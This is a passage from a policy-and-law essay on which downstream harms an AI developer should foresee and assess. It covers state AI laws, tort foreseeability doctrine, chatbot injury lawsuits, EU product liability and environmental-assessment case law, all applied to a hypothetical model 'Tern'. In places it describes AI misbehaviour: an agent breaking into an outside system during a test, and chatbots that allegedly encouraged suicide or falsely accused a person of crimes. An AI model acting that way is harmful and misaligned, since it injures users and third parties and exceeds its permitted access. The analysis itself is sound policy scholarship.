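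The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the company, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It gets access to the unredacted versions of what the company has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks and reports, including whether it follows its own framework. An auditor could find that Tern's developer had promised to review a model before extensive internal use and then skipped the review. The auditor would not have to ask whether the developer should have examined the model's effect on job applicants, or whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

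The table shows how Tern's six harms fare under the EU's Code and the three state laws.

| Harm | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent enters an outside system | Relevant to loss of control and cyber offence; reportable if serious | Usually too small to count |
| 2. Stolen weights | Covered by cyber offence and the security rules | Frameworks must cover weight security; a later attack counts only if it is large enough and the model acts without meaningful oversight |
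| 3. Biological weapon | Always assessed | Counts if the help is expert-level and the disaster large enough |
| 4. Hiring tool | Considered, but the developer may conclude that it is not systemic | Does not count |
| 5. User in crisis | Considered in the same way; a death or serious injury is reportable | Does not count |
| 6. Lost jobs | Considered in the same way | Does not count |

### Room for federal rules

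No federal statute imposes comparable duties. According to *Trust but Verify*, the federal government is considering similar questions, and California's experience could help it make better policy. All three state laws allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements.

California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal reporting rules instead, but it must still send the state its summaries of risks from internal use. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits of how companies assess catastrophic risks.

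## How do courts decide whether a distant harm was foreseeable?

The three state laws would not count the death of a single user in crisis (harm 5), but the user's family could still sue Tern's developer under tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation for wrongs other than broken contracts. The court would have no list of harms that count, so a judge or jury would decide, after the death, whether the developer should have foreseen it.

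Many of these claims allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Judges developed the rules of negligence case by case. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* traces them to the idea that responsible people think about the consequences of their actions, including how others will react. It would be unfair to punish someone for a consequence nobody could have expected, but everyone has to consider the probable ones.

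### Duty, breach and scope

The family would have to show that the developer owed the user a duty of care, that it breached this duty, that the breach caused the death, and that the death was within the scope of the developer's liability. American courts often call this last requirement proximate cause. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and scope, but in a different way for each.

The best-known case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Two guards helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package of fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales further along the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty because the guards could not have foreseen any danger to a person standing where she was. They may have been careless towards the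 man with the package, but she could not sue over a wrong done to him. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to the world at large and that courts should limit liability by deciding how far to trace the consequences.

Cardozo's rule excludes very few people when the defendant makes a general-purpose model, because almost anyone is a foreseeable victim of something the model might do. A railway guard could picture the handful of people near a dropped parcel, but Tern's developer knows that Tern may have hundreds of millions of users and that some of them will hurt others.

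To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court weighs how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was against the burden of preventing it. Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Tern's developer therefore could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals also skipped tests for mental-health harm. Kierans and colleagues add that a court may use voluntary AI standards as evidence of what is reasonable, so ignoring them could be expensive even where no law requires them.

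To settle the scope of liability, courts decide which consequences of a careless act the defendant must pay for. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), a ship's crew spilled furnace oil in Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working and caught fire. The trial judge had found that the crew could foresee the oil fouling the wharf but not burning on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's operators were not liable for the fire, because a defendant is liable only for a foreseeable kind of damage.

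The owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and they won in 1966. Their evidence showed that the engineer of the ship that spilled the oil should have recognised a slight risk of fire and could have removed it at no cost by stopping the spill. A small chance of harm can therefore count when the harm would be serious and easy to prevent.

The result under *The Wagon Mound* depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of damage. Suppose Tern's developer had foreseen that some users would follow dangerous medical advice, and a user died after a long conversation about despair. If the court describes the damage as physical injury to a vulnerable user, the death was foreseeable. If the court describes it as suicide after a philosophical conversation, the developer has a better argument that it was not. Courts do not usually require the exact sequence of events to be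 foreseeable, so they are more likely to accept the broader description.

The Third Restatement of Torts has a more precise test. Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, and courts often follow them. Under this test, a court identifies the risks that made the conduct careless and considers whether the injury resulted from one of them. For example, an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child is careless because the child might shoot someone. If the child instead drops the gun on someone's foot and breaks a toe, the adult is not liable for that injury.

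This harm-within-the-risk test would also limit a developer's liability for a poor evaluation. Suppose Tern's developer carelessly skips its biological tests and releases the model a month early, and during that month a customer loses money by following Tern's tax advice. The tests would have delayed the release and so prevented the loss. But skipping them was careless because of the risk of weapons, not the risk of bad tax advice, so the developer would not be liable for the customer's loss on the basis of that carelessness.

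The Third Restatement also advises judges not to use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care in ordinary cases. This leaves foreseeability mainly to juries, who consider it when deciding whether the defendant breached that duty and how far liability extends.

### When someone else does the harm

A developer will often argue that a customer or user did the harm. Courts sometimes agree that a later act was a "superseding cause", which ends the earlier party's liability. They traditionally treated suicide as one, with exceptions, and often deliberate crimes too. But the argument fails if the later act is what the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a security firm that leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by arguing that a burglar committed the theft.

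Tern's developer would therefore have trouble calling a theft of its weights (harm 2) a superseding cause, since preventing theft is the purpose of its security. It would have the same trouble if weak filters let a novice get help with a biological weapon (harm 3). Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm that other people cause, and argue that AI companies should also be responsible for misuse. The comparison works well for stolen weights but less well for misuse by ordinary customers, because a nuclear operator doesn't hand out fuel to the public, while a company like Tern's developer makes its money by giving strangers access.

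Under product liability law, which covers injuries from defective products, a manufacturer must design for misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as people standing on chairs. A ban in Tern's terms of use would not make the banned conduct unforeseeable, and might show that the developer had foreseen it.

When a customer builds a product on Tern, the developer may rely on the component parts doctrine, under which the supplier of a sound part is not usually liable for the finished product. The supplier can be liable if the part was defective, or if it substantially participated in integrating the part and the integration made the product defective. Suppose a clinic's software uses Tern to decide which patients need urgent care. If Tern was sound, the developer has a good defence if it only sold access, but a weaker one if its engineers helped design the software. This gives developers a reason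 not to help customers who would benefit from it. It is also hard to say whether a part is sound when it has no fixed purpose.

Under the informed intermediary doctrine, a drug company can usually warn the doctor instead of every patient, and a supplier of industrial chemicals can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass a warning on. A developer could make the same argument if it told the clinic's software firm about Tern's known errors and reasonably trusted the firm to act on the warning. The argument is weak if the customer lacks the expertise to understand the warning, and it does not apply to the public chat service, where people use Tern directly.

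These doctrines often lead courts to divide responsibility instead of placing it all on one party. In a recent case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Tesla argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The jury assigned about two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and the rest to Tesla, so Rane is only partly right that the jury found this argument unconvincing.

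### What judges have decided about AI injuries

The leading American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he died because of long, intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users create and talk to fictional characters. She also sued Google and the app's founders. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. A judge at this stage assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the app caused the death.

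Three of her conclusions matter for a model developer:

- **Duty:** the companies could owe a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk. Florida law makes this fairly easy to establish. Its courts consider the general danger when they decide on duty, and leave the particular injury for later.
- **Product:** the app counted as a product if the alleged defect was in its design. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, this did not extend to the ideas or expression in the app.
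- **Supplier:** Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Brittain (2025), in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, reports that Conway also refused to rule out liability for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct.

The conclusion about Google is the most relevant to Tern, but Google's alleged role was unusually close to the harm. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations behind that conclusion, including that Google had invented and first built the underlying model and had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's reply that the two companies are entirely separate and that it did not create, design or manage the app. A company that only sells access to a finished model is further from the harm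 than Garcia alleges Google was.

The parties settled, so no jury tested these allegations (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The ruling therefore shows that a court can hear such a claim, but not that Garcia would have won.

Judges made several further rulings in 2026, mostly about procedure. In February a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April federal judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had objected that a similar case was already under way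 in state court.

Seeborg's reasoning bears on foreseeability. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he thought that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused the son's suicide. An evaluator could make the same distinction. A test for whether Tern encourages self-harm may miss a conversation that makes a user dangerous to someone else.

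Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a case about a harm that the claimant had repeatedly reported. Robert Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of crimes. He says he first complained publicly in December 2023 and that Google's lawyers received notices from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his claim date from after those notices.

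In a US defamation case, a public figure must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, which is harder to prove than foreseeability. Adams also applied Delaware's low standard for letting a claim proceed, and Google had accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory. But the case illustrates how complaints can change a developer's position, because a false accusation against one person among billions is hard to predict but becomes much easier to predict after that person has complained to the developer's legal department.

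### What claimants have only alleged

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 in *Raine v. OpenAI*. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) summarises their allegations that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependency, gave their son information about how to harm himself, and lacked adequate safeguards. In its formal answer, OpenAI attributed the death at least partly to misuse of ChatGPT, including unforeseeable use, so whether the misuse was foreseeable is in dispute. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that question, or to have decided after a trial whether the developer of a general-purpose chatbot should have foreseen a user's suicide.

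By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over alleged psychological harm, injury or death (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Thirty new suits came from victims of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, who accuse OpenAI of assisting the attacker and failing to warn the police. Dupré cites a Wall Street Journal report that, months before the attack, OpenAI debated whether to alert police about the attacker's violent conversations. OpenAI closed her account instead, and she opened another.

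In a different case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. The Tumbler Ridge claimants can point to a particular user whom the company had already discussed. In the Florida case, the court may have to decide whether the shooting was foreseeable if OpenAI could predict only that some users would plan violence.

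Another recent suit involves an intermediary, a school. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Google negligently supplied a dangerous version of Gemini on school laptops, and that Gemini encouraged their 13-year-old daughter to plan her suicide. Google might argue that it relied on the school to supervise its pupils, but a school has little expertise in how language models behave with children in distress.

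Developers also have defences that do not depend on foreseeability. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google, sued over the suicide of a man who used Gemini, argues that the complaint is about the chatbot's words and not its design. If courts accept this, the constitutional protection of free speech could defeat a claim however predictable the harm was. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have usually treated software as a service, which could rule out product liability. It also says that many negligence claims are likely to depend on causation. A family may prove that a developer foresaw the danger but fail to prove that the chatbot caused the death.

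### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under rules from 1985. Under both, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but does not have to prove carelessness.

The new Directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that people use over the internet. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not qualify by themselves. The user in crisis may therefore be covered, but the rejected job applicant (harm 4) and the office workers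 who lose their jobs (harm 6) need other laws.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, which other products they might use with it, and whether the product can keep learning after release. The claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer could foresee the particular injury. The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not if it merely failed to discover the defect itself.

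A court judges most products as of the day they went on the market. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, as Tern's developer does by running the service and updating the model, the court judges the product as of the day that control ends. Tern's developer therefore couldn't defend a dangerous fault in 2028 by showing that the model met the standards of 2027, when it was released. A company that publishes its model's weights might argue that it gave up control the day it published them, but the Directive counts the ability to supply updates as control, so the argument may fail.

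A company that later modifies a model can also become liable. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the Directive. They want the threshold to be the same as the one for becoming a new provider under the EU AI Act. They suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the original model so that testers can check whether a fault existed before the company's changes. If the original behaves well in standard tests, they consider it reasonable to blame those changes.

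The copy would be useful evidence, but I would not treat it as decisive, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. If Tern's developer knows that its safeguards disappear after a day of harmless extra training, it has foreseen the fault even though the original model passes every test. Hacker and Holweg do make an exception for original developers that fail to provide adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

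### Negligence, strict liability and use inside the company

American law could develop in several directions. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against model developers. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it is flexible enough for a model with many uses, and partly because it takes better account of benefits to other people. A developer receives only some of the value its model creates, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

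Negligence also suits harms that arise before release better than product liability does. Product liability generally concerns things that a business sells or distributes, and Ramakrishnan counts internal deployment and the storage of model weights among the areas where product liability has limited scope. A negligence claim can concern careless conduct at any stage, so the company whose systems Tern's agent entered during a test (harm 1) could sue over the test itself, even though nobody outside the developer had ever used Tern.

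That company would face two difficulties under present law. First, it may have suffered only financial loss, which negligence often doesn't cover. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. Second, the company might be unable to identify the training decision that made the agent misbehave. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury hear the case without further evidence of carelessness if the behaviour closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety.

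This second proposal would make foreseeability easier to prove when nobody can explain the model's behaviour. It would help less with the hiring tool, which may discriminate without appearing to malfunction.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (forthcoming 2027) argues for strict liability and punitive damages for advanced AI, which would give developers a reason to reduce even risks that a court might not have expected them to notice. Foreseeability would still matter, because under the Third Restatement, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires a foreseeable and highly significant risk that remains even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer could therefore argue that nobody had foreseen the danger of training a particular model.

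Rane would keep foreseeability but have courts presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that nobody should use AI where a mistake could seriously hurt people. This is because people cannot reliably predict how an AI system will behave, since it can sound human and fail in ways that humans do not. Developers at least know to expect surprises and can test for them. They could rebut the presumption by publishing full analyses of the model's behaviour, or by having independent testers try it on a representative sample of real uses. For a general-purpose model, the hard part would be agreeing on which sample is representative.

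### The 2026 model bill

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a template for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. It would classify the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A developer would be responsible for harmful output even if nobody had foreseen it, and could not defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously.

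Foreseeability would still matter in other parts of the bill. A developer would no longer count as the manufacturer if a third party had "substantially altered" the model and the alteration was the proximate cause of the harm, but the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen the change. Routine fine-tuning would not qualify, nor would any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. A company that published weights could therefore rarely blame someone for removing the safeguards. Under these rules, the developer would remain responsible in many cases where a third party's actions would previously have relieved it of responsibility.

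The developer, distributors and deployers could each be liable for all of the harm if their conduct was a proximate cause of it. They could then claim contributions from one another, and a court would consider how much each had known about the model's risks. The bill would also cancel contracts that require customers to cover the developer's liability. An injured patient could therefore sue Tern's developer even if the clinic's software firm had agreed to pay for everything.

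The claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective. The bill lists evidence for courts to consider, including the security of the weights, protection against foreseeable misuse, and tests in any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use the model. The bill comes close to defining in law which harms an evaluation should cover, and its scope is wider than California's because it includes severe psychological harm to one person.

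The bill is less clear about models that a company never releases. It defines deployers to include anyone who uses a model for their own purposes, but much of it is written for models that have been deployed or released, and it does not expressly remove the usual limits of product liability. For Tern's behaviour in a training run, a negligence claim, which the bill still allows, would be safer.

### Courts act after the injury

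Even with perfect liability rules, there would be a delay between a harm and the court's judgment. Garcia's son died in February 2024, and the first important ruling came fifteen months later. The case then settled without a finding on whether the company should have foreseen his death. Courts produce so few answers that they are a poor guide for someone choosing tests today.

Defenders of tort law argue that companies change their behaviour because they expect to be sued, long before any judgment. That is probably true for harms such as those to a user in crisis, where lawsuits are already common and a developer can estimate what they might cost. It is less true for disasters whose damages exceed what the company is worth. A developer worth $100 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from a $100 billion one, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the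 larger one. Even much smaller claims may be hard to collect. Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026, and Dupré quotes its reference to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds".

Congress faced a version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident and ties the limit to the available insurance. As Kierans and colleagues point out, this helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident can do. Similar insurance for AI would be useful, but it couldn't undo a pandemic. Courts can sometimes order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, but the claimant usually has to show that serious harm is imminent, which is difficult for outsiders who know little about what happens during training.

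### When a written risk becomes evidence

A developer that looks for distant harms creates documents that claimants' lawyers can use to show what it knew. In 1981, a California appeal court upheld punitive damages against Ford partly because the company's own crash tests had revealed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank. An AI company's lawyers might reasonably worry that a memo about users in crisis would be read to a jury as similar evidence. The result is Rane's paradox, in which the people best able to foresee a harm have the least incentive to look for it. Ramakrishnan considers this weak incentive one of the main faults of tort law for AI, since society relies heavily on developers to discover and disclose the risks of their own models.

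Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers as evidence that good records of how a nuclear operator managed its risks could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Records can plausibly help a company that dealt sensibly with the risks it found and hurt one that did little about them. But a company can't know beforehand what its search for risks will find, or whether a jury will later think its response was enough.

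If the allegations are right, OpenAI is in a weaker position over the Tumbler Ridge shooting than over the Florida one, because its staff had noticed the Tumbler Ridge attacker and debated what to do. In the Florida case, it can argue that it could not have known. A cautious company could conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor conversations closely, which would make the next attack harder to prevent.

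Negligence law holds a developer responsible for what it should have known as well as what it did know. But the claimant must show what a reasonable test would have found, and the developer controls the model and most of the evidence. The model bill would require developers to keep records of their tests for at least six years after deployment or release, and would let a court presume that any missing relevant records were unfavorable to the developer. The EU's Directive allows a court to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company refuses. These rules make it risky for a company to skip an expected test, but give it no reason to investigate harms that nobody yet expects it to test for.

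Legislators could protect some of that investigation from use in court. There is a precedent in air safety, where claimants in American damages suits can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports but can use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer's speculative analysis of possible harms, but not its test results or its decision to release the model. Broader protection could deprive families like Garcia's of the evidence they need most.

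Ramakrishnan's preferred remedy is regulation before release, in which a government body or neutral experts check that developers are investigating their models' risks properly. A developer would then have to explain why it had not studied a harm, even before anyone had been injured.

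## How have courts bounded environmental assessments of projects with downstream effects?

Since 1970, environmental laws have required officials to study the effects of projects such as railways, dams and oil wells before approving them. Many countries now have such laws, and people who think a study left something out can challenge the approval in court before construction begins. Judges have therefore spent decades deciding which of a project's consequences belong in its assessment. Oil projects are especially hard cases because a well, or a railway that carries oil, usually does far less damage where it is built than people elsewhere do by burning the oil.

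Environmental assessment laws differ from AI evaluation in two ways. They bind public authorities that approve other people's projects, whereas an AI developer usually approves its own. They are also procedural, which means courts decide only whether officials knew enough when they approved a project. An authority that has studied a harm properly can still decide to accept it.

### A railway in Utah

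The Uinta Basin in Utah has large reserves of waxy crude oil, which producers transport by truck over mountain roads. In 2020 a group of seven counties applied to build an 88-mile railway connecting the basin to the national rail network, so that oil could reach refineries on the Gulf Coast. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, had to write an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA).

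The statement ran to about 3,600 pages, including its appendices and replies to the public. It covered the effects of building and running the line, such as damage to wetlands, in much more detail than the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Board estimated that the additional oil could produce up to 0.1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, about as much as Sweden does. It approved the railway in December 2021. One member dissented because the line's "entire purpose" was to stimulate oil production.

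Several environmental groups and Eagle County, Colorado, which nearly all the oil trains would cross, challenged the approval. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them. It held that more drilling and refining were reasonably foreseeable, and that the Board should have used the expected train traffic to estimate emissions in the regions receiving the oil. The Board argued that it had no power over wells or refineries. But it had to decide whether the railway served the "public convenience and necessity", and the judges thought this included foreseeable environmental harm. In their view, the Board had to study the oil's effects because it could refuse the railway over them.

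In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight US Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse this decision, but they disagreed about why.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that courts must give agencies a lot of freedom to decide what goes into an environmental impact statement, and that the D.C. Circuit had misread NEPA. The statute concerns the "proposed action", so an agency must consider the effects of the project itself, even if they occur far away or much later, as when run-off harms fish many miles down a river. But the agency need not consider the effects of a separate project that the first one makes possible, such as houses that someone might build near a new highway. The wells and refineries were separate from the railway in time or place, other companies would decide whether to build or expand them, and other agencies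 regulated them. The Board did not have to consider their effects, even though it could foresee them, because in Kavanaugh's view a separate project breaks the chain of proximate cause, a concept he borrowed from tort law.

This rule depends on what counts as a separate project. The Board had written that the railway and any future drilling were "not two phases of a single action", and the majority agreed. Kavanaugh accepted that there could be a grey area, for example when homes and a ski resort are built next to each other at the same time, and told courts to accept any reasonable line an agency draws. He also distinguished what an agency should do as good practice from what a court may order it to do, so his opinion limits what courts can demand but does not settle the best scope for an assessment.

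The majority's reasons were partly practical. Kavanaugh thought fear of lawsuits had led agencies to write ever longer statements, which delayed even wind and solar farms. Congress had already responded in 2023 by limiting most statements to 150 pages and two years of preparation.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the other three, relied on a narrower ground. In her view, an agency is not responsible for harm it could not lawfully have prevented. American railways are common carriers, which must carry any cargo on reasonable request, so the Board could not ban oil from the line. She concluded that the Board also had no power to reject the line because of what other people would do with the oil, so a longer study would have given it information it could not use. She also wrote that an agency's duty to study environmental harm grows with its authority to consider and prevent that harm.

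### An oil well in Surrey

A year earlier, Britain's highest court had reached the opposite result in a case about a developer's plan to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey over 20 years. Surrey County Council first advised the developer to assess the effect of the oil on the climate, but later accepted an assessment that covered only emissions from the site. The site would emit about 141,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over the life of the project, while burning the oil would release about 10.6 million tonnes, or 75 times as much.

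In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), three of the five judges held that the council had acted unlawfully by approving an oil project without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. The rules, which came from an EU directive, required an assessment of the project's likely significant effects, both "direct and indirect". Everyone in the case agreed that if the project went ahead, the oil would inevitably be refined and burned, and that the resulting emissions were easy to estimate. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, concluded that these emissions were an effect of the project. He reasoned that refining did not break the causal chain because it did not change the oil's basic nature or intended use. He also held that the developer's lack of control over where people burned the oil did not matter, because the developer controlled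 whether the oil was extracted.

Lord Leggatt contrasted oil with steel. A steelworks supplies material for cars, aircraft and many other products, and the emissions from those products depend on so many later decisions that an assessor could reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate was possible. In 2022, Ireland's Supreme Court had decided a case between these extremes, about a cheese factory that would buy 4.5 per cent of the country's milk. The factory might have encouraged farmers to keep more cows, but the judges found this effect too speculative to measure and did not require the planners to assess it.

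Lord Sales dissented in the Surrey case, partly because he thought a local council was the wrong body to address a problem that central government handles through national policy. The majority answered that national policy could affect the council's decision about the wells, but did not excuse the council from finding out the wells' effects. The same reasoning applies to mass job losses (harm 6). A private company should not set a country's employment policy, but it can publish what it knows about the jobs its model is likely to replace.

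The American and British rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts were interpreting different statutes and a railway can carry things besides oil. The more important disagreement is about discretion. The American majority told courts to accept any reasonable boundary an agency chooses, while all five British judges rejected the idea that two councils could reach opposite but equally valid answers, on the same facts, about whether the emissions were an effect of the project.

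American courts defer to agencies partly because agencies have expertise. An AI developer has expertise too, but its claim to deference is weaker because it has a financial interest in keeping its assessment narrow.

### Staged assessment and project splitting

Large projects often need several permissions, and an authority may not know enough to assess everything when it considers the first. Environmental law deals with this through staged assessment. In the EU, governments assess the likely effects of a general plan or programme, and then assess the individual projects within it in more detail. The EU's Court of Justice has held that officials can't skip the first assessment just because a second will follow. It has also held that an assessment should happen as early as possible, while it can still influence the decision.

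Developers can abuse staging by dividing a project into pieces that each look harmless. Under EU rules, for example, an oil project automatically needs an assessment if it will extract more than 500 tonnes a day. A company planning to extract 900 tonnes a day might apply for two projects of 450. EU law prohibits such project splitting, or "salami-slicing", if it serves to get around thresholds or avoid a proper assessment. Assessors must also consider a project's effects combined with those of other existing or approved projects.

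An AI developer could do something similar with updates. Suppose Tern's developer releases ten versions in a year, each slightly better than the last. If the company compares each version with the previous one, it may never find a change large enough to require a new assessment, even though the tenth is far more capable than the first. Anthropic's rule on separate analyses avoids this problem because it compares a new model with models the company has already analysed.

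### Leaving the assessment until later in Norway

Norway approves offshore oil production in three stages. It first opens an area of sea after a broad assessment and a public consultation. It then licenses companies to explore, which does not formally require another assessment. To extract oil, a company must then submit a plan for development and operation, normally with its own assessment and consultation.

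In 2016 Norway's government granted ten exploration licences in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic and Young Friends of the Earth challenged them, arguing that nobody had properly assessed their effect on the climate, including emissions from exported oil and gas. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that this assessment could wait until the final stage of approval.

The organisations then lost at the European Court of Human Rights too, in *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025). *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) reports that the judges unanimously found that Norway had not violated the right to respect for private and family life. But the judges did treat exploration and extraction as connected. Exploration doesn't always lead to extraction, but in Norway nobody can extract oil without exploring first, and the need for further permits did not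 break the causal chain. The companies had since given up all ten licences, but this made no difference because people have a right to information about a risk whether or not it later materialises.

The Strasbourg court's reasoning is closer to the British ruling than to the American one. For the American majority, a separate later project can remove a harm from the assessment altogether, whereas in Strasbourg the later decision affected only when the harm had to be assessed.

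The European Court of Human Rights also said that the assessment must eventually estimate the project's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the oil abroad. Public authorities must consider whether the project is compatible with their duties under national and international climate law. The public must be consulted while all options are still open and the pollution can realistically be prevented at source.

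The judges found that Norway's process up to 2016 had not been fully comprehensive. They accepted the delay because there were several safeguards at the final stage. The table compares these safeguards with the position of Tern's developer.

| Why Norway could wait | Position of Tern's developer |
|---|---|
| Extraction needs another approval, and an exploration licence gives no right to it | The developer normally approves its own release |
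| The government must refuse a plan if climate and environmental considerations require it | Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer must find systemic risks acceptable, but it sets the standard |
| A full assessment comes before approval | The Code requires one before the model goes on the market, but the developer may decide that discrimination or job losses are not systemic |
| The public has its say before the decision | The Code and the three state laws require no public consultation on a release |
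| Affected people and organisations can challenge the approval in time | There is usually no official approval to challenge, and a court order to stop is hard to get |

The Norwegian safeguards also had gaps. The ministry could waive the final assessment, and it had apparently approved several oil projects without considering the emissions from burning the oil. The European Court of Human Rights warned that widespread waivers could completely undermine the purpose of assessment. The Norwegian Supreme Court's statement that the government had a constitutional duty to refuse harmful plans, a recent opinion from the EFTA Court, and the government's assurance that it would assess these emissions in future reassured the Court. The government's assurance is the weakest of these, since it had apparently approved projects without such an assessment.

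In its May 2025 opinion, the EFTA Court, which interprets European single-market rules for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, required national courts to undo the unlawful consequences of a missing assessment as far as national law allows. An authority may carry out the missing assessment while a project is under way, or even afterwards, but only if this doesn't help anyone evade the rules and the assessment also covers the damage already done. A late assessment of an oil field may still be useful because some of the oil remains in the ground. If a company has already published a model's weights, a late assessment can inform decisions about later releases, but the company can't recall the existing copies.

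### How the tests fit a model developer

These cases suggest four tests for deciding which later harms a developer should assess, and when: whether the harm is inevitable, whether it depends on a separate later decision, whether the developer has authority over the later step, and whether going ahead commits anyone irreversibly.

Inevitability is a good reason to include a harm, but a harm shouldn't be left out just because it isn't inevitable. Tern is more like steel than oil, since its effects depend on what thousands of customers decide to build. Nobody can say in advance that a particular hiring tool will discriminate (harm 4). But some harms are close to certain in total. If hundreds of millions of people use Tern, some of them will turn to it in a crisis (harm 5), and the developer doesn't need to know who they are, just as the British judges didn't need to know where people would burn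 the oil. However, the developer can't calculate the size of the harm, because there is no figure for conversations comparable to the 3.22 tonnes of carbon dioxide that an official in Surrey could count for each tonne of oil.

The test is least useful for rare disasters. Help with a biological weapon (harm 3) is far from inevitable, but it is one of the main reasons to assess models. Even the EU directive, which requires only that an effect be likely, covers a project's vulnerability to major accidents and disasters separately. A developer needs a similar exception for improbable but very large harms.

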